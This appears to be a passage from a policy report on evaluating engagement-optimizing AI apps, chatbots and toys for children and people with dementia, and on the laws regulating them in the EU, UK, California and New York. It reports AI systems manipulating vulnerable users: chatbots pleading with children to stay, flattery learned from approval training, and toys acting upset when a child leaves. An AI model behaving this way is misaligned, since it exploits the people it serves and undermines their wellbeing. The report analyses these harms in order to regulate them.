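A second trial is testing that. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. According to Veeva, the main outcome is how closely people keep to the recommended brushing over 19 weeks. With 115 people in each group, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. The first trial enrolled only adults and, according to Syfrah, excluded anyone who couldn't use a mobile device because of cognitive or physical impairments. The monitoring methods may carry over to children and people with dementia, but we can't assume the results will.

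Other small patient groups face the same problem. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a planned trial with 150 heart patients over about 36 weeks. About half will get the learning algorithm. Everyone will stay in their assigned group, so the groups can be compared throughout the trial, but it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.46 standard deviations or more.

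Learning from large existing records can make a policy look more effective than it is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Some learned treatment policies seemed to bring improvements, but these shrank once the analysis corrected the reward for confounding, meaning differences between patients that affect both the treatment they get and how they fare. An app's records have the same problem if the children who use it most also have parents who read to them every night, because the reading may explain some of their progress.

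A commercial product with many users can run a proper comparison. If one user in ten stays on the trusted policy, about 3,900 children in total are enough to detect an average difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Harm to a small minority is much harder to detect this way. If an update sets 2% of children back by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 39,000 children in each of two equal groups. Reading the transcripts of children who did unusually badly would probably reveal the harm sooner.

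The comparison group may also miss out on a better product. That is easier to justify when the trusted policy is decent and the developers don't yet know which is better. If the adaptive version turns out to be clearly better on the true outcome, it can become the trusted policy for the next comparison.

A care home with 40 residents is too small for a useful group comparison, because two groups of 20 would reliably reveal only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The home could instead randomly choose each evening whether a resident's tablet uses the adaptive playlist or a fixed one, then compare her evenings with each playlist. After a few months, this could show which playlist leads to calmer evenings, as long as the effect of one evening doesn't carry over to the next. It can't show whether months of adaptive music change the course of her illness.

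## What do laws and regulators forbid or require?

Laws rarely require the maker of a children's app to measure whether children are better off. They mostly control things that are easier to inspect, such as what data a system uses, what features it includes and whether anyone may sell it. Medical software is the main exception, because its makers need evidence that it works.

### Exploiting age or disability

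The law that comes closest to regulating the objective itself is Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article bans an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- *It exploits a vulnerability.* The vulnerability must come from a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Age includes old age, and disability includes mental and intellectual impairments, so the ban can protect both the four-year-old and the woman with dementia.
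- *It materially distorts behavior.* This can be the system's objective or just its effect. A company can therefore break the law without meaning to, for example if its talking app learns by itself to plead with children to stay.
- *It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.* The harm can fall on the user or on somebody else, and it can build up over time.

The examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) include a toy that keeps children interested by setting them increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, in return for digital rewards and praise. Another is a game that analyzes each child's behavior and gives personalized, unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The examples for older people include scams that exploit reduced mental capacity, and an assistance robot that forces people into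 activities.

Most of these are obviously dangerous, but the harms in this field are usually less dramatic. Suppose the picture-word app maximizes minutes of use and takes half an hour a day away from play and conversation. The child is vulnerable and the app changes her behavior, but it's unclear whether the harm is significant. A regulator could test whether children who use the app know fewer words, but would need a very large trial to detect a small loss, and the company could then argue that so small a loss isn't significant. The words "reasonably likely" help somewhat, because the regulator doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen.

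### Rules about data

Article 5(1)(f) of the same act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or heart rates, so a program may still guess from a pupil's wrong answers that she is frustrated. The Commission's guidelines treat inferring pupils' interest or attention as banned, but allow software that only tracks where a pupil's eyes are pointing during an online exam.

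In a European school, the story-reading bear would be a borderline case under the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, because it uses gaze as a stand-in for attention. The robot Tega, which treated a lively face as a sign of engagement, would probably be banned there. The ban covers only workplaces and education, so it would not stop either from being used in a child's bedroom. In a care home, it protects staff but not residents. Where the ban doesn't apply, the act generally classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight.

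On 14 July 2025, the Commission published guidelines for social media and video-sharing sites on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act. It advises platforms to base recommendations to minors mainly on explicit signals, such as topics a child has picked or posts she has asked not to see, and to rely less on viewing time and clicks. It also advises them to switch off autoplay and push notifications for minors by default. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform meets its legal duty to keep minors safe.

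That advice suits a fifteen-year-old better than a four-year-old, who may choose a button because it wobbles. The Digital Services Act's duties to minors also don't apply to the picture-word app, because it shows its own material, not users' posts.

Britain's Children's Code does apply to such apps. It came into force in September 2020, and companies had a year to comply. Under the code, they should not use children's personal data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, and should keep profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason not to. The code discusses autoplay, reward loops and continuous scrolling as ways of keeping children online, and recommends caution where the evidence on them is unsettled. These rules indirectly limit what an app can optimize, because it can't adapt to a child without data about her. A company could easily justify using a girl's taps to choose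 her next word, but it would be much harder to justify using them to predict when she is about to quit and keep her playing.

### Rules about features

American states have mostly restricted particular features. California's AB 1709, which takes effect in January 2027, forbids platforms to give users under 16 an "addictive feature". The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026), defines this as a feature "intended to maximize engagement" that foreseeably leads to compulsive use. The law names personalized feeds and autoplay, and lets the state's attorney general add others. Knowing violations carry fines of up to $50,000 per affected child.

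The law defines a feed as covering only media that users have made or shared, so an app that picks from its own word list isn't a feed. But the law doesn't define autoplay or limit it to such media, so a children's video app could be covered if autoplay is a significant part of the service. Even a feed may offer the next video in an existing series if the video doesn't start automatically. This resembles the version of "Coco's Videos" in which preschoolers regularly put the tablet away themselves. The company may still use its remaining features to maximize the minutes users spend on the app.

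California's SB 1119 regulates the behavior of companion chatbots, which talk like humans and can sustain a relationship with the user. It protects everyone under 18, and its main duties start on 1 July 2027. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported the law.

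The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets defaults that only a parent can change. The chatbot can't send push notifications or carry memories of one conversation into the next, with some exceptions for users of 16 and 17. Sessions end after an hour, and the daily limit is two hours. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
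- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- praising or flattering the child excessively.

Training on user approval can produce flattery without anyone asking for it, so a company that trains this way will have to test for it. The law also lets companies use children's conversations only as far as necessary to provide the service the child asked for, keep people safe or obey the law. A company might argue that it needs the conversations to improve its chatbot, but it is unclear from the text whether training is a permitted use.

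A company must assess and reduce the risks to children before releasing a new or "substantially modified" chatbot. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it does it. This works for a product with two releases a year, but a system that changes slightly every night could change a lot without any single update reaching the threshold. Companies must have an independent audit by 2029, but those with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need one before 2032. That delay probably covers most startups that make products for small children.

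New York also passed a law in October 2026 against unsafe chatbot features for minors, including ones that foster emotional dependency (Hughes, 2026, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*). According to Hoodline (2026), the bill takes effect 180 days after becoming law, which would be in spring 2027.

### Engagement in court

Whether these laws last depends on the American courts, because companies argue that choosing what to show people is a form of free speech. An earlier California law, SB 976, bars platforms from sending minors feeds based on their past behavior unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block it, but Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*).

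Davila accepted that a platform expresses a view when it removes posts about self-harm, because that is a value judgment. But he wrote that a personalized feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". A platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that the user will watch them, and no one at the company has to judge the videos to be good.

If the ruling means that ranking by predicted viewing is not expressive, a feed that teachers arranged to help children learn words might have more protection as speech than one that maximizes viewing time. That would benefit a developer who wants to optimize for learning. But the comparison to a mirror poorly describes what optimization does to a young child. A system that learned to use moving backgrounds like those in the toy-monster experiment would change the child's behavior as well as reflect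 it.

Davila decided only that the companies were unlikely to win, so the case isn't over. He refused a second request later in August, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies then turned to the Ninth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California's attorney general was defending the law there in October. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Meta, Google and TikTok also sued in November to stop AB 1709 before it takes effect, making similar free speech arguments.

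Other cases concern whether companies must pay for harm their designs have already caused. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for a young user's addiction to social media and awarded $6 million, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict shows that a jury can treat features that keep people watching as a cause of injury, but it concerns one person and doesn't establish which objectives are lawful.

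Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, has been the companies' other main defense. The Ninth Circuit held in August that the law can protect a company from liability but not from being sued, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by American states that its products harm children. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that Meta also agreed to changes similar to AB 1709's limits on endless scrolling and autoplay. The settlement isn't a court finding, but it may change products for more children than the verdict does.

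### Bans on AI toys

New York and California have both banned a whole kind of product. New York's governor signed its ban on 24 November 2026, after tests by a consumer group found toys that discussed sexual topics and acted upset when a child wanted to leave. California's governor had signed a similar ban in September. The details below come from the text of the laws in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), except New York's age limit, which comes from Hughes.

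| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | 90 days after signing, about 22 February 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ends | Five years after it starts | 1 January 2031 |
| Which toys | For children of 12 and under | For children under 16 |
| What the toy must contain | An "AI companion" | A "companion chatbot" |
| Enforcement | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation | Civil lawsuits |

California's text sets no starting date, so the state's usual date of 1 January applies. Both states' bans cover making the toys as well as selling them.

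Both laws ban only some toys that use AI. California's definition requires human-like conversation and the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. New York uses the definition from its earlier law on AI companions, which covers systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship, partly by remembering previous conversations. A doll that answers questions but keeps no memory of the child might fall outside both bans. The story-reading bear probably would too, because it holds no open-ended conversation, even if its makers trained it purely to keep children looking at it. California's law covers only physical products, so a chatbot on a tablet isn't a toy under it, but SB 1119 will regulate the chatbot if it is a companion.

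### Evidence for medical software

In medicine, a company has to supply evidence before it sells a product. The FDA requires a reasonable assurance that a new kind of device is safe and effective. Later devices can often take the easier route of showing substantial equivalence to an existing one. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines clinical benefit to an individual in terms of a "meaningful, measurable, patient-relevant clinical outcome". A score on a laboratory test of attention is measurable, but the trials of EndeavorRx left it unclear whether such a score is relevant to patients.

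Whether a product needs this evidence depends heavily on what its maker claims. If the maker of the music tablet advertises it as a treatment for agitation in dementia, the maker is selling a medical device. If it advertises the same tablet as a way to relax, the FDA will probably treat it as a low-risk wellness product and leave it alone. The picture-word app becomes a medical device only if its maker claims it treats a condition such as a language disorder.

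Adaptive software raises a further problem, because the version that patients use next year may not be the one that regulators assessed. The staircase that adjusts difficulty in an attention game is fairly easy to deal with, because regulators can examine its rule in advance. But in the United States, changing the rule itself normally requires a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

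Since December 2022, American law has allowed companies to get approval for some changes in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with its device. The FDA's guidance, which it finalized in December 2024, asks for three parts:

1. a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
2. a protocol for how it will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version and release it
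3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

A company can release a new version to patients without another submission only if the version stays within the plan and passes its tests. The changes must also keep the device within its intended use, so a company couldn't use a plan to turn an attention game for children into a dementia treatment. Under a related rule in the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

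A plan like this is much stricter than anything that governs a children's app, which can change its policy every night without telling anyone. But the plan is only as good as the test it names. If the test is a computerized attention test, the company can tune the game towards it with the regulator's approval. The plan would be safer if it also required evidence from school or home.

### Adults with cognitive impairments

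Medical rules apply at any age, but most of the other protections stop at 16 or 18.

| Rule | Children | Adults with cognitive impairments | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, exploiting vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes, through age or disability | February 2025 |
| AI Act, emotion recognition | At school | At school or work | February 2025 |
| Digital Services Act guidelines | Under 18 | No | July 2025 |
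| UK Children's Code | Under 18 | No | September 2020 |
| California, AB 1709 | Under 16 | No | January 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Under 18 | Only if the company covers everyone | July 2027 |

Thongbue Wongbandue died after setting out to meet a Meta chatbot. California's SB 1119 restricts romance and claims of being human, but those restrictions would not automatically have protected him even if he had lived there after July 2027. California also requires a notice to users of any age when a chatbot could mislead a "reasonable person" into thinking it is human, but the people who most need the notice may not reason as that standard assumes.

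The difference is understandable, because a platform can ask for a date of birth, but asking whether a user has dementia would be intrusive, and many people in the early stages don't know they have it. Automatic restrictions for adults with a diagnosis would also conflict with the UN committee's view that support should follow their will and preferences. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to identify the individual customer. It judges a sales practice by its effect on an average member of a vulnerable group, including people with a mental infirmity, if the trader could reasonably foresee that the practice would affect that group in particular.

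Under SB 1119, a company that doesn't want to check ages may apply the children's protections to everyone, which incidentally covers confused adults too. The time limits and other defaults stay on until the company knows that the user isn't a child. The woman with dementia could therefore lose them if somebody confirms her age to get rid of the two-hour limit. For products sold specifically for dementia care, it would make more sense to attach the duties to the product, since the maker already knows who the users are.

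### Bans or outcome tests?

Supporters of bans think that waiting for proof puts the burden on families. "Parents can't compete," California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said when he signed the state's new laws, according to Lecher. New York's ban is also easy to enforce. An inspector can find out whether a toy contains a chatbot far more easily than whether it has made a child lonelier, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that anybody was injured. This argument is stronger for users who can't report harm, such as four-year-olds, because a regulator that relies on complaints will receive few from them.

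The main objection to bans is that they also remove benefits. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that the toy ban denies children potentially useful technology and discourages investment. Children may lose something, since the personalized version of Tega seemed to help them learn words. But Tega only chose among books that experts had picked, so we can infer little from its success about a chatbot in a shop-bought teddy bear.

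Restrictions on features face different objections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked Newsom to veto AB 1709. Its *Request for veto* (2026) argues that a stripped-down version of social media would stop young people from speaking and finding information, and that the law creates severe privacy problems. The bill began as a complete ban on social media for children, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026) praised the final version for regulating the design while letting children stay on the platforms. Neither argument applies easily to preschoolers, who don't use YouTube Kids for political organizing and lose little if the next cartoon doesn't start automatically.

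A temporary ban makes most sense if somebody uses the time to find out whether the product helps. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026), New York's bill originally required a study, due within four years, of the toys' educational value, their risks to development and the effectiveness of parental controls. The amended text that became law omits the study and has no exception for research, so a New York laboratory that builds a talking bear for a trial may be breaking the law. In 2032 legislators could face the same decision with little more evidence than they have now.

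An outcome test covers every way of reaching a bad result, including ones no lawmaker thought of. It also allows a toy that does teach children words. Its cost is a serious drawback, because a small company can't easily run a trial with well over a thousand children.

The evidence will usually be inconclusive, so much depends on who has to prove what. Under the AI Act's ban on exploitation, a product stays on the market unless a regulator can show that significant harm is at least reasonably likely, whereas medical rules keep it off the market until the maker shows a benefit. Full medical rules would be excessive for a picture-word app, but under the current rules the child bears all the risk when the evidence is unclear.

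Since 2020, Germany has provisionally listed health apps for public insurance coverage, normally for a year, if their makers have promising early data. The maker must then show a positive effect in a comparative study or lose the listing. Schools and care homes could buy adaptive software on similar terms, if someone other than the maker chose which outcome the study measured.
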